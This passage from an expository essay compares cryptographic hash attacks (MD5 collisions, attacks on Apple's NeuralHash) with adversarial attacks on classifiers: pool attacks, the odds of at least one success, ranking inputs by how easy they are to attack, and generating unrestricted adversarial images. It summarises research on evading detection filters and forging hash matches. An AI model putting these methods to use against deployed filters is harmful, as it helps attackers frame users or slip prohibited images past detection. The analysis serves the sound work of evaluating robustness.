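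Such a pair is dangerous if somebody will sign the innocent input, because the signature is then also valid for the malicious one. The Flame malware used an MD5 collision around 2010 to forge a certificate for a server that delivered a malicious Windows update to an Iranian government network, according to Ars Technica's *Recent advances push Big Tech closer to the Q-Day danger zone* (2026).

None of this allows an attacker to match a document that somebody else has already signed. Stevens reports no effective second-preimage attack on MD5, so the attacker still has to create both files together. In February 2026, Guo, Li and colleagues announced an improved theoretical attack on the harder problem of finding an input for a given MD5 hash, in *Dual-Syncopation Meet-in-the-Middle Attacks*. But more than twenty years after the first collision, the practical attacks on MD5 still depend on the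 attacker choosing both inputs.

### Choosing the input before the function

An attacker may also be able to choose only one of the two inputs, or may have to choose before seeing the function. Rogaway and Shrimpton (2004), in *Cryptographic Hash-Function Basics*, worked out how these cases relate. They consider a family of hash functions and a key that picks one of them. Unlike a signature key, this key is not secret.

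In the standard definition of second-preimage resistance, both the key and the first input are random. The attacker sees them and must find a second input with the same hash. In target collision resistance, the attacker picks the first input before learning the random key, then looks for a match. In collision resistance, the attacker learns the key before picking either input.

Each definition is stricter than the one before it. Rogaway and Shrimpton showed this with deliberately flawed hash functions. One gives the all-zeros input and the all-ones input the same hash, whatever the key. An attacker who receives a random 256-bit input has a 1 in 2^255 chance of getting one of those two, so the flaw hardly affects second-preimage resistance. But an attacker who can choose the first input can pick all zeros and always succeed. An average over random test images has the same weakness, since a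 few images that are very easy to attack barely change it.

Another of their functions has a pair of colliding inputs that depends on the key. An attacker who knows the key can compute both inputs, so the function is not collision resistant. It can still be target collision resistant, because in that setting the attacker must choose the first input before seeing the key and can't tell which to pick.

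A signer can therefore stop an attacker from preparing a colliding pair of documents in advance by drawing a fresh hash key after receiving each document and signing the key together with the hash. The attacker still chooses the first document, but has to find a second one that collides with it after the key is known.

### Three attacks on Apple's NeuralHash

In August 2021, Apple proposed using hashes to check photographs that users upload to iCloud against a list of known images of child sexual abuse. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) explains that hashes let a company look for such images without storing them. A cryptographic hash would be useless here because changing one pixel changes the hash. Apple instead used NeuralHash, a *perceptual hash*, which is meant to give the same result for pictures that look alike. A neural network turns each picture into 128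 numbers, and a further calculation turns those into 96 bits.

Suppose first that an attacker wants a collision, meaning any two different-looking pictures with the same hash. A GitHub user called Asuhariet Ygvar published a reconstruction of NeuralHash on 17 August, according to OSnews, or a day later, according to Motherboard. Cory Cornelius produced a collision within hours, Motherboard reported in an article quoted in *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021). Apple replied that the reconstructed version was not the final one. By noon on 18 August, *Apple’s NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (2021) had reported the collision and predicted that innocent pictures matching prohibited ones would come next.

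Collisions also occur between pictures that nobody has altered. In Roboflow's *neuralhash collisions* (19 August 2021), Brad Dwyer searched 1.43 million pictures from the ImageNet collection. Most of the matches were between copies or slight variants of one picture, which NeuralHash is meant to match, but a nail also matched a ski, and a hatchet matched a nematode worm. The pictures form about a trillion pairs, so if the 96-bit hashes had been random, the chance of even one such match would have been about 1 in 10^17. Dwyer nevertheless thought that NeuralHash did better than expected, and that the result was plausibly consistent with the rate of false matches Apple had reported.

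NeuralHash collisions are easier to find among faces. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found several between different-looking pictures of faces after only 2^16 evaluations. Trial and error should take about 2^48 if the 96-bit hashes are random, but a perceptual hash is designed to give similar pictures similar hashes, and faces look more alike than unrelated objects do. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel needed no knowledge of how NeuralHash works, and Apple reproduced all their results. They call these the first natural collisions in NeuralHash, although Dwyer had published two in 2021.

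A collision alone does not incriminate anyone, because neither picture has to be on Apple's list. As with MD5, it becomes useful if the attacker can get one of the two pictures accepted, here by having it added to the list.

An attacker who wants to frame someone usually needs to match an existing hash. Eric Rescorla, in Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?*, explains why this is much easier with NeuralHash than with a cryptographic hash. Similar pictures have similar hashes, so an attacker can alter an innocent picture step by step, keeping the changes that bring its hash closer to the target. Rescorla treats Cornelius's pair as one picture altered to match another, which would make it more than just a collision. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also credit Struppek and colleagues with matching given hashes through changes too small to see.

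This attack is much harder without the network's internal parameters. *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NEURALHASH* (Bhatia and Meng, 2022) describes an attack that relies only on submitting pictures and reading their hashes. It blended 250 pictures in varying proportions, repeatedly keeping and recombining the blends closest to a target hash. For 150 targets, the best blends matched far more bits than chance would explain, but none matched all 96. With the parameters, attackers could match a given hash almost as soon as they could find any two pictures with the same hash, whereas for MD5 the gap between these two abilities has lasted for decades.

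Apple's system had other safeguards besides NeuralHash. The list of hashes was secret, though an attacker who had one of the listed images could compute its hash. An account needed several matches before Apple could decrypt anything. Apple would then check the matching pictures with a second, secret hash, and people would review those that matched again. Educated Guesswork judged that, with these safeguards, the first collision changed little.

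Someone who wants to share a listed image has the opposite problem. They start with a fixed input and must change its hash without visibly changing the picture. This would be trivial with a cryptographic hash, because any change to the image changes the hash. Bhatia and Meng did it for NeuralHash by blending in a little of an unrelated picture. In one case, a mixture of 95% petrol pump and 5% cassette player looked like the original pump but had a different hash. The attack worked on all 10,000 pairs they tried. The average similarity to the original was 0.981, where 1 means identical, although a few badly chosen pairs scored below 0.7.

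Saying that NeuralHash "has collisions" therefore leaves out how easily someone could frame a user or evade the check. The requirements also conflict. A hash that changes less when a picture changes slightly is harder to evade, but this smoothness also helps an attacker move an image's hash towards a target. Apple withdrew its proposal after criticism over privacy and security, though NeuralHash remains on its devices.

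### Where the comparison breaks down

Every hash function has collisions, because there are more possible inputs than hashes. Its security therefore depends on how hard collisions are to find. Rogaway and Shrimpton explain that this is awkward to define for a single fixed function, because a short program that prints a colliding pair always exists, even if nobody knows how to write it. Their definition of collision resistance therefore draws the function at random. In the games for classifiers, by contrast, the attacker succeeds if a winning input exists, unless the game also limits the attacker's computing power, as Garg and colleagues do.

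For most classifiers, a winning input is also easy to find. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of ordinary inputs, an attacker who submits such inputs at random has an even chance of finding an error within 69 tries. The equivalent attack on a 128-bit hash function without known weaknesses takes about 2^64 tries. If the rules allow the attacker to submit any input in the test set, a single error on that set means the attacker has already won the equivalent of the existential game.

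Lengthening a hash helps the defender far more than improving a classifier does. Halving a classifier's error rate doubles the number of random tries the attacker needs. Adding two bits to a hash also doubles the length of a search for collisions, and adding forty bits makes the search about a million times as long. Reducing a classifier's error rate by a factor of a million would be far harder, and even a perfect score on a finite test set wouldn't prove that no errors remain.

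An ordinary classifier has no equivalent of the proof that forging a signature is as hard as factoring. Training reduces the number of errors on a sample of data, but gives no reason to think that the remaining errors are hard to find. The signed inputs of Garg and colleagues do have a comparable guarantee, but it doesn't cover an attacker who can choose any input.

The reason for ruling out forgeries on gibberish also applies less well to many classifiers. The designer of a signature scheme can't know which messages will matter, but the owner of a spam filter has a fairly good idea. A string of random letters that gets past the filter doesn't help a spammer sell anything, so the closest equivalent to an existential forgery is a misclassified message that can still sell something.

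## Picking the easiest input from many

The watch seller's easiest way to find such a message is the test set attack, which here means sending ordinary pitches until the filter lets one through. Gilmer and colleagues point out that every defence they surveyed is open to this attack, because each had some reported errors on its test set.

Their example is Not Hotdog, a phone app that judges whether a photograph contains a hot dog. It is fairly accurate on everyday pictures, but Twitter users posted photographs that fooled it, including a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume. The users presumably had no special knowledge of machine learning, and they could not see inside the app. The dachshund had been dressed up, but the granola bar and the traffic cone were ordinary objects that the app misclassified.

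### The chance of at least one success

Suppose that a classifier is wrong on a share p of ordinary inputs, and that an attacker submits n of them at random. Each try fails with probability 1 − p, so all n fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1%, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding within 100 tries and a 95% chance within 299. Let m be the mean number of tries up to and including the first success. The attacker always makes one try, which fails with probability 1 − p and leaves the attacker to start again. So m = 1 + (1 − p)m, which gives m = 1/p, or 100 tries here. The mean is higher than the 69 tries that give an even chance, because a few attackers need several hundred.

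An attacker who never submits the same picture twice does slightly better. If a test set of 10,000 pictures contains 100 errors, the average number of tries needed to find one falls from 100 to 99, and the attacker is certain to succeed by the 9,901st try. An attacker who has a copy of the classifier can run the whole test set in private and submit only a picture that the classifier gets wrong.

A much lower error rate doesn't necessarily protect the classifier. Gilmer and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on artificial data in which the error rate was below one in 100 million. An attacker submitting random inputs would need more than 100 million tries on average to find an error, but one who searched deliberately could reliably find errors. The formula therefore applies only to an attacker who picks inputs blindly.

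Goodfellow used this gap to argue against his own co-authors, who held that more errors among the inputs open to an attacker should only make a classifier easier to attack. He replied that the number of errors usually matters less than whether they are easy to find, easy to repeat and common to many classifiers. For instance, one simple attack calculates a single step away from the starting image. The images it can reach are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible images, but most undefended classifiers get them wrong.

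The two views conflict when a defence removes errors of this predictable kind but adds ordinary ones. Goodfellow would decide whether to use the defence based on how often attackers are present. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow compared classifiers this way and found that one defended classifier was worth using only if attackers of the assumed kind were present at least 7.1% of the time. But that calculation averages errors over inputs, so it doesn't cover an attacker who needs only one error.

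### Pools of altered inputs

The formula also works for attacks that perturb the input, if p is the share of inputs that the attacker can alter successfully, which is one minus the robust accuracy. At 60% robust accuracy, p is 40%, so an attacker with five random pictures succeeds on at least one with probability 1 − 0.6^5, or 92%.

| Robust accuracy | 1 picture | 5 pictures | 20 pictures | 100 pictures |
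|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 92% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 10% | 41% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |

A defender who wants to limit an attacker with 100 pictures to a one-in-ten chance of success therefore needs a robust accuracy of about 99.9%. The same arithmetic applies to any system that takes many inputs, including language models.

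These figures are for an attacker who can try every picture. Gilmer and colleagues note that a social network might ban someone the first time they try to upload a prohibited image. In that case, having 100 pictures gives the attacker no better chance than having one picked at random, unless the attacker can tell in advance which picture to send.

They also assume that the pictures are independent draws from the same data as the test set. Pictures in a real pool are often more alike, for example when they are frames from one video or photographs of one person. Five copies of the same picture all succeed or all fail, so the chance that at least one succeeds stays at 40%.

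Most real pools fall in between. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pictures come in two equally common kinds, and an attack works on 70% of one kind and 10% of the other. The average is still 40%. If all five pictures in a pool are of the same kind, picked at random, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is 70% instead of 92%. It is lower because an attacker with five pictures of the hard kind usually fails, while five of the easy kind are more than the attacker needs. But an attacker who knows which kind is easy can take all five from it and succeed 99.8% of the time.

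With a varied pool, an attacker can also succeed more often than the formula predicts. In the earlier example of ten photographs, of which the attacker could disguise only one, an attacker who holds all ten always succeeds. Ten independent draws at the same 10% rate would include a success 65% of the time.

### Distance to the decision boundary

Some inputs are easier to attack because they lie closer to the decision boundary. Let d(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer on x. An attacker with a size limit ε can succeed on x only if d(x) is at most ε.

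For a classifier that compares a weighted sum of pixel values with a threshold, d(x) is the gap between the sum and the threshold, divided by how fast the sum can change as the picture changes. A picture is therefore easy to attack if its sum is close to the threshold, or if the sum is very sensitive to small changes. Neural networks have curved boundaries, so the same calculation only estimates d(x) for them.

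An attacker who must use x₀ has to cover the distance d(x₀) to the boundary, while a pool attacker has to cover only the smallest of d(x₁) to d(xₙ), which can be far below the mean. If distances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 for a pool of any size, but the smallest distance averages 0.09 in a pool of ten and 0.01 in a pool of a hundred. A certificate gives a lower limit on d(x) for one x, so it doesn't show how close the boundary is to the other inputs in the pool.

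### Ranking the pool before the attack

In *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019) tested how well an attacker can find the easiest input without seeing inside the target classifier. Their attacker can send images to the target and read the probability it gives to each label. Each query takes time, may cost money and risks exposure, so the attacker wants the most successes for the fewest queries. The attacker also has other classifiers for the same task, called local models, and can attack them without querying the target.

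Attackers could already use these resources in two ways. In a transfer attack, the attacker alters an image until it fools the local models, then submits it to the target, hoping to fool that too. This takes one query and usually fails. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, it worked for 3.4% of images. In an optimisation attack, the attacker works on the target directly, making small changes to the image and observing how the probabilities change. This nearly always worked on ImageNet, but took thousands of queries per image. Suya and colleagues combined the two by starting the optimisation attack from the altered image that had failed to transfer. They still measured the size of the perturbation from the original image.

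They then added a two-phase ranking. In the first phase, the attacker alters every image to fool the local models and records how many models each image fools and how many small steps this takes. The attacker then submits each altered image once, starting with those that fool the most local models and breaking ties in favor of those that needed fewer steps.

In the second phase, the attacker uses the target's outputs for the images that failed. If the attack has to produce one particular wrong label, each output shows how far that label's probability is below the top label's. The attacker runs the optimisation attack on these images in order of this gap, starting with the smallest.

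A ranking could save more queries when the images differ more in how many they need. Suya and colleagues measured this by attacking all the images and sorting them by the number of queries each took. On ImageNet, the easiest tenth of the images that had not transferred took 1,522 queries each on average, against 14,828 overall. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, the figures were 51 and 933. These are reductions of about 90% and 95%, but an attacker could achieve them only by knowing in advance how many queries each image would take.

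This table compares the total queries needed with the real ranking, which was based on guesses, with a perfect ranking, and with a random order. The CIFAR-10 classifier had been trained to resist small perturbations, and any wrong label counted as a success. The ImageNet classifier had no such training, but the attacker had to make it output the label it rated least likely.

| Goal | Perfect ranking | Real ranking | Random order |
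|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 successes from 1,000 images | 10 | 20 | 24,054 |
| CIFAR-10, 100 successes from 1,000 images | 108 | 826 | 251,917 |
| ImageNet, 1 success from 100 images | 1 | 28 | 15,046 |
| ImageNet, 10 successes from 100 images | 34,949 | 78,844 | 285,855 |

To reach ten successes on ImageNet, the real ranking used 72% fewer queries, but still more than twice as many as a perfect ranking.

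Most of the drop from 24,054 queries to 20 comes from trying every image once before using more queries on any of them, as the attacker with the ranking does. The attacker in the last column finishes with each image, however long that takes, before starting on the next. Suya and colleagues also tested single tries in random order, and ten successes on CIFAR-10 then took 101 queries. This matches the 1/p rule, since about one altered image in ten transferred. Starting with one try per image therefore reduced the number of queries from 24,054 to 101, and the ranking reduced it from 101 to 20.

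On ImageNet, the ranking does not seem to have helped find the first success sooner. About three of the 100 altered images transferred, so trying the images one at a time in random order should find the first success after about 25 queries, while the real ranking took 28.

Ordering the inputs was more useful after the attacks that transferred from the local models had been used up. The second phase needed 26,336 queries to get ten more successes on CIFAR-10 in random order, 3,465 in the order suggested by the local models, and 1,248 in an order based on the target's own replies.

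When the attacker skipped the local models and started from unaltered ImageNet photographs, ranking them by the target's replies meant the first success took 32,490 queries, compared with 22,178 in a random order. Ranking did help the attacker reach ten successes, which took 257,594 queries instead of 421,365. Suya and colleagues suspect that ImageNet classifiers fit natural photographs too closely, so the probabilities for an unaltered photograph are a poor guide to how hard it is to attack.

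These query counts are out of date. *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025) lists an average of 401 queries and a 99.8% success rate on ImageNet for a later method, the Square attack. That figure is for attacks that accept any wrong label, so it isn't directly comparable with the 14,828 queries for the least likely label. Still, when attacks need fewer queries, ranking the inputs can save fewer of them.

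In *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), the attacker receives one correctly classified image and a budget of n queries, and fails if the budget runs out. A pool attacker can give up on a hard image much sooner and try another. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all images take 100 queries and the other half take 10,000. An attacker who finishes every image uses an average of 5,050 queries per success. One who gives up on each image after 100 queries uses an average of 200 per success, and doesn't need to predict which images are easy.

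### Fragile photographs

Suya and colleagues used 100 ImageNet photographs. In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) used all 19,025 photographs in ImageNet's validation set that seven networks classified correctly. The networks ranged from AlexNet, an early design, to vision transformers, which were then new.

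Ozbulak and colleagues first tried changes that required no calculation, namely adding random noise and making the whole picture lighter or darker. No pixel could change by more than 38 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. These changes altered the answer of at least one of seven networks for 9,615 photographs, about half, which they call fragile. A photograph could qualify easily because it got several rounds of noise and had to fool only one of the seven networks, so noise would fool any particular network less often.

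They then used three standard attacks to alter photographs to fool one network, and checked whether each altered photograph also fooled the other six. Repeating this for all seven networks gave 42 pairs. Averaged over the three attacks, 585 photographs fooled the second network in fewer than five of the 42 pairs, and 1,743 did so in more than 25.

Running all these attacks to find easy photographs takes a lot of computation, so Ozbulak and colleagues looked for a faster method. They divided the probability of a network's second most likely class by that of its most likely class. The closer this ratio is to 1, the less confident the prediction. The table gives success rates for photographs altered using one network, DenseNet-121, and submitted to another, ResNet-50. "Easiest" and "hardest" refer to the tenths of the photographs with the highest and lowest ratios.

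| Attack | Hardest tenth | All photographs | Easiest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner (CW) | 1.7% | 15.0% | 48.6% |
| Projected gradient descent (PGD) | 7.4% | 29.4% | 69.2% |
| Momentum method (MI-FGSM) | 53.2% | 68.2% | 81.7% |

With PGD, one photograph from the easiest tenth is as useful to an attacker as three to four random ones. The choice matters less with the momentum method, which succeeds on more than half of even the hardest photographs. Having a pool to choose from therefore helps most when the attacker's method is weak.

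The experiment probably understates what a pool attacker could do. Ozbulak and colleagues left out the 62% of validation photographs that at least one network already got wrong, and an attacker would start with those. They believed attackers could use fragile photographs to get around defences, but did not test this.

Their own concern was fair comparison between attacks. They drew 10,000 samples of 1,000 random photographs, a common test size, and found that transfer rates could differ by up to 12.5 percentage points between the highest and lowest samples. That is roughly the spread that chance alone produces between the extremes of 10,000 samples. For the PGD figures in the table, about 95% of samples should fall within three points of the average. Random selection is therefore fairly safe in an evaluation, unlike deliberate selection, which can move the result by 40 points.

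### Predicting which inputs are easy

A picture that is easy for one attack method is usually easy for others, which makes a ranking of inputs more useful. Raina and Gales (2023), in *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, tested this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a version with 100 categories. They measured how "attackable" a picture is by d(x), the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer, and compared the rankings that different attack methods produced. The rank correlations, where 1 means the same order, were between 0.82 and 0.95.

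Raina and Gales then trained a small network to recognise attackable pictures from the internal workings of three classifiers, and tested it on a fourth classifier it had not seen. They compared it with the simpler rule of picking the pictures on which the three classifiers are least confident. They scored both methods by F1, which combines the share of flagged pictures that are attackable with the share of attackable pictures that are flagged.

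The trained network scored 0.68 on CIFAR-10 and 0.83 on CIFAR-100 at finding pictures that were easy to attack on all four classifiers. The simple confidence rule scored 0.64 and 0.83. The trained network had a large advantage only in finding unusually robust pictures, where it scored 0.57 on CIFAR-100 and the simple rule scored 0.07. Raina and Gales conclude that confidence is an inadequate guide to a picture's distance from the boundary. But a pool attacker has no use for the robust pictures, and low confidence identified the easy ones almost as well as the trained network did.

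The results for text are very different. Raina and Gales (2023), in *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, repeated the exercise on film reviews and tweets, with attacks that replace words. The rankings from two such attacks, TextFooler and BAE, hardly agreed, with correlations below 0.2. A detector trained on TextFooler was no better than simple confidence at finding the texts that were easy to attack with BAE.

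They attribute this to the rules of each method. One allows any close synonym, for example, while another takes its replacements from a language model. Each method therefore has its own permitted set S(x), and the nearest error for one method may lie outside another's set. This means an attacker with a single review can gain a lot by switching methods. Used separately, four methods each fooled the classifiers on 61% to 85% of the film reviews that the classifiers had got right. At least one of the four worked on 96% to 98% of those reviews.

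These results also show correlated errors in real data. On BERT, one of the classifiers, the four methods failed on 19%, 36%, 22% and 19% of reviews. If the failures were independent, all four would fail together on 0.3% of reviews. They failed together on 3.9%, about thirteen times as many, so some reviews are hard for every method. The success rates may overstate what the attacker can do, because Raina and Gales warn that the methods' default limits can allow unnatural text.

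For images, an attacker with full access to the classifier can estimate difficulty without running an attack. Xu, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?*, did this for detectors that find pedestrians in street scenes, where the attacker wants a person to go undetected. Their estimate is a refined version of the gap divided by the rate of change. Let g be how far the detector's confidence in a person lies above its threshold, on a logarithmic scale. Let b be how fast g falls in the steepest direction, and κ how much the slope bends along the way. After a change of size r in that direction, the remaining gap is approximately

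g − b·r + ½κ·r²

The estimated difficulty is the r at which this first reaches zero. If there is no bend, it is simply g/b.

Xu and colleagues compared these estimates with the number of steps that two attacks needed on two collections of street scenes. For PGD, the rank correlations were 0.98 and 0.92. PGD follows the same slope that the estimate uses, which may explain why they were so high. For TOG, which targets the detector's confidence that an object is present, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.70.

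A picture with several pedestrians is a small pool of inputs, because the attack succeeds if the detector misses any one of them. Xu and colleagues therefore score each picture by its easiest person. This worked less well for TOG on one collection, where the correlation fell from 0.74 for pictures with one person to 0.50 for pictures with three. They suggest that how hard this attack is also depends on how the detections of several people interact.

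Their attacker has to attack every picture and uses the estimates to decide how many steps to run on each, not which pictures to attack. On one of the two collections, this raised PGD's success rate by 5.8 percentage points over assigning the same step allowances at random, and by 3.5 points over an equal split. On the other, it did slightly worse than an equal split.

A pool attacker could use the same estimates to decide which picture to attack first, but this would save only computing time. The estimates require full access to the detector, and an attacker with that access can already test every picture in private. Suya's attacker, by contrast, ranked images to avoid queries that might expose the attack.

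## Making an input without a starting point

The pool attackers all began with existing pictures, but an attacker with a free choice of input may have no picture to start from. Without an original to stay close to, the attacker has to look for an input that people would label one way and the classifier another.

Song, Kushman and colleagues defined this search in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018). Let O be the set of images that look real to people, and let o(x) be the label people give to an image x in that set. The attacker wants any x in O for which f(x) ≠ o(x). This is the free-choice game, with O as the allowed set and human judgement as the true label. In their example, an attacker replaces a stop sign with one made to fool the classifier. The new sign can be smaller or use a different font, as long as people still read it as a stop sign.

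### Searching a generator for errors

Almost every possible arrangement of pixels looks like static, so the attacker needs a way to stay inside O. Song and colleagues used a generative model, a neural network that turns random numbers into new pictures. It learns alongside a second network, the discriminator, which is trained to distinguish its pictures from real ones. The model also takes a label, so g(z, y) is a new picture of class y made from a list of random numbers z. An auxiliary classifier, trained at the same time, checks that the picture belongs to the requested class.

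Suppose that the attacker wants a 3 that the target classifier reads as an 8. The attacker draws a random list z⁰, asks the generator for a 3, and then adjusts the numbers in z to make this total as small as possible:

L = L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂

L₀ falls as the target classifier becomes more confident that the picture is an 8, and L₂ falls as the auxiliary classifier becomes more confident that it is a 3. L₁ penalizes any number in z that moves more than a small distance from its value in z⁰. The λs set the weight of each term.

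The search starts from z⁰, but the attacker draws this list of numbers and can draw another if the first one fails. Song and colleagues included L₁ because without it the search might end at the same picture every time. They also tried adding a little noise to the finished picture. If the generator could only return existing test images, this version of the attack would be much the same as an ordinary perturbation attack.

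Finally, people have to confirm that the picture is a 3. Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, labelled each picture, and the majority answer became its label. The workers could answer "N/A" if a picture looked wrong or fitted no class. On ordinary MNIST digits, the majority agreed with the official label 99.6% of the time.

Song and colleagues first attacked two MNIST classifiers with certificates, proofs that the classifier's answer cannot change within a stated distance of a given image. The certificates guaranteed that changes of up to 0.1 per pixel could fool the classifiers on at most 35.0% and 5.8% of given images. For each classifier, the search produced 1,000 misclassified pictures for each digit. People saw the intended digit in 86.6% of the pictures that fooled the first classifier and 88.8% of those that fooled the second. The rates were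 by far the lowest for the digit 1, at 48.3% and 57.3%.

These percentages are shares of pictures that had already fooled the classifier, whereas the certified limits are shares of given images that an attacker could alter successfully. At 88.8%, the first picture the search produces will usually be enough for an attacker who needs only one error.

The next table covers classifiers trained on perturbed images to resist such perturbations. Each generated image had to make the classifier assign one particular wrong label.

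| Pictures | Small perturbations (PGD) | Generated | Generated, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SVHN house numbers | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| CelebA faces, labelled male or female | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

Song and colleagues warn against comparing the columns directly, since PGD could aim for any wrong label but had to keep its changes small.

The generated pictures worked mainly on the classifier they were made for. Song and colleagues took the pictures that had fooled the robust MNIST network, and whose labels people had confirmed, and tested them on a network of the same design without the protective training. It labelled 95.1% of them correctly, and 78.3% of the ones with added noise. An attacker without access to the target would therefore have had much less success.

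### Why the certificates still hold

Song and colleagues say that their attack did not break the certified defences. Each proof covers only the images near one given image, and the generated pictures were outside those regions. In a later paper, *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019), Dunn, Pouget and colleagues picked ten generated digits that looked like training images and searched the whole training set for the closest match to each. Even the nearest match had a pixel that differed by 0.838 on a scale from 0 to 1, over eight times the certified distance.

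An attacker could also go beyond the certified distance by making bigger changes to a given image. When Song and colleagues let PGD change pixels by up to 0.31 on one certified classifier and 0.2 on the other, it succeeded on 86.0% and 83.5% of images. When people saw an altered digit next to a real one, they picked out the altered one 92.9% and 87.6% of the time, compared with 76.8% and 78.2% for generated digits. Guessing would give 50%, so the generated digits were less conspicuous but still often detectable, though this matters only if somebody looks at the inputs.

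### A generator that adapts to its target

In Song's attack, the generator stays fixed, and each picture takes 100 to 500 rounds of search. Dunn and colleagues instead changed the generator. They trained it to produce realistic digits, then trained it further with a reward for every digit the target classifier got wrong.

The two aims conflicted because the adjustments that made pictures more misleading pointed in almost the opposite direction to those that made them more realistic. When the reward for errors applied at every training step, nearly every picture fooled the classifier, but the pictures were noticeably unrealistic. Dunn and colleagues therefore applied the reward only in a random share of the training steps, and made it shrink quickly once the classifier had got a picture wrong.

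After this training, each new picture takes a single pass through the generator, which makes the attack 400 to 2,000 times faster than Song's, though no more successful. On the stronger of the two certified classifiers, people saw the intended digit in 80% of the misclassified pictures, compared with 88.8% for Song's attack. On a classifier with no protection the figure was 90%, so the certified training helped only a little.

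The adaptive generator did much better against a defender who trains on the attack's pictures. When Dunn and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures from Song's attack, it soon resisted that attack, because a fixed generator has a limited range. They then tested their own attack over 30 rounds of training. In each round, they adapted a fresh generator to the current classifier, added 80,000 of its pictures to the training set, and trained the classifier until it got almost all of them right. After the 30 rounds, a newly adapted generator could still fool the classifier with over 80% of its pictures. But that figure counts every picture the classifier labelled as something other than the digit the generator was asked for, and some of those pictures may have been badly drawn.

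### Losing the right answer

In an ordinary perturbation attack, the altered image takes its label from the original, so a badly drawn digit is rarely a concern. Gilmer and colleagues call this way of labeling images "label propagation". They note that it covers only a tiny part of the space of possible images, and that the rest is difficult to evaluate automatically.

An attack that searches a generator's output for inputs where the classifier disagrees with the intended label will also tend to select bad drawings. These can make up a much larger share of the apparent errors than of the generator's output. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a generator draws 10,000 digits, of which 1% are unrecognisable, and that the classifier is wrong on 1% of the good ones. If the classifier also disagrees with the intended label on every bad drawing, there are 199 apparent errors, and 100 of them are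 bad drawings.

Dunn and colleagues found this effect when they left out the adaptive training. The generator then fooled the classifier much less often, and people saw the intended digit in only 66% of the pictures that did fool it. They also report that an earlier generator from Sharif's group had a success rate of 8.34% on MNIST, which fell to 0.83% once the group kept only the digits that people could probably read.

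Inheritance also becomes less reliable as changes to a given image get larger. Naderi, Goli and Kasaei (2021), in *Generating Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Three Parameteres*, shift three points on an existing picture and warp the rest to match. Although each warped picture has an original, they still asked people to judge the results, and by that standard the attack succeeded on 93.5% of the digits they tested.

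Another way to know the correct label is to choose it before generating the input. Bouras, Makris and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis*, did this for the laser scanners on self-driving cars. The classifier labels every pixel of a scan, for example as road or car. Their generator works from a map that gives the correct label for each pixel. It is a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and removes it step by step until an image appears. Once the scene has taken shape, each further step also nudges it towards causing more classifier errors.

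The check is reliable only to the extent that the generator follows the map. Bouras and colleagues therefore produced each scene twice from the same noise, with and without the nudging, so that any difference must come from the attack. The scene made without nudging serves as a kind of original, created after the fact.

When an attack generates photographs of everyday objects, its design can make the correct label unclear. In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested NatADiff, a 2025 attack that generates each picture from noise with a prompt that names both the true class and the wrong one. If the picture has features of both, a classifier that gives the second label may not be wrong. Chen and colleagues measured picture quality with FID, which compares a whole set of generated images with a set of real ones,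 so a good score does not confirm the label of any one picture.

The table compares NatADiff with attacks that alter a given photograph. It gives the average accuracy under each attack for eleven ordinary classifiers and for four trained against perturbations.

| Attack | Begins with | Ordinary classifiers | Trained against perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Photograph | 89.4% | 83.2% |
| NatADiff | Noise and a prompt | 34.3% | 34.5% |
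| APA-GC | Photograph | 17.7% | 16.5% |
| Chen's attack, up to 720 queries | Photograph | 12.1% | 9.6% |

Chen's attack and APA-GC, which had to use a given photograph, succeeded more often than NatADiff, which could make any picture. Chen's attack could query the target, but APA-GC, like NatADiff, had to rely on other classifiers. This is the hardness inversion that Gilmer and colleagues warn about, so NatADiff's lower success is due to its method, not the difficulty of the free-choice game.

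### Confident labels for meaningless pictures

Some images have no correct label. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced images that people could not recognise but that classifiers labelled with high confidence. They began with random images, made random changes, and kept whichever version raised the classifier's confidence in some label. A network trained on MNIST soon labelled patches of static as digits with 99.99% confidence.

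Static worked less well on a network trained on ImageNet. After 20,000 rounds, the median confidence across its 1,000 labels was 21.59%, although 45 labels had an image that scored at least 99%. Regular patterns, built from repeated and symmetrical shapes, reached a median of 88.11% in 5,000 rounds. These images had some features of the objects they were labelled as. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. People could often see the reason for a label once they knew the label, but would not have guessed it from the image.

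Nguyen and colleagues then added a "fooling images" class and retrained the network. On MNIST, the retrained network learned to recognise the old fooling images, but the same procedure produced new ones that fooled it, even after many rounds of retraining.

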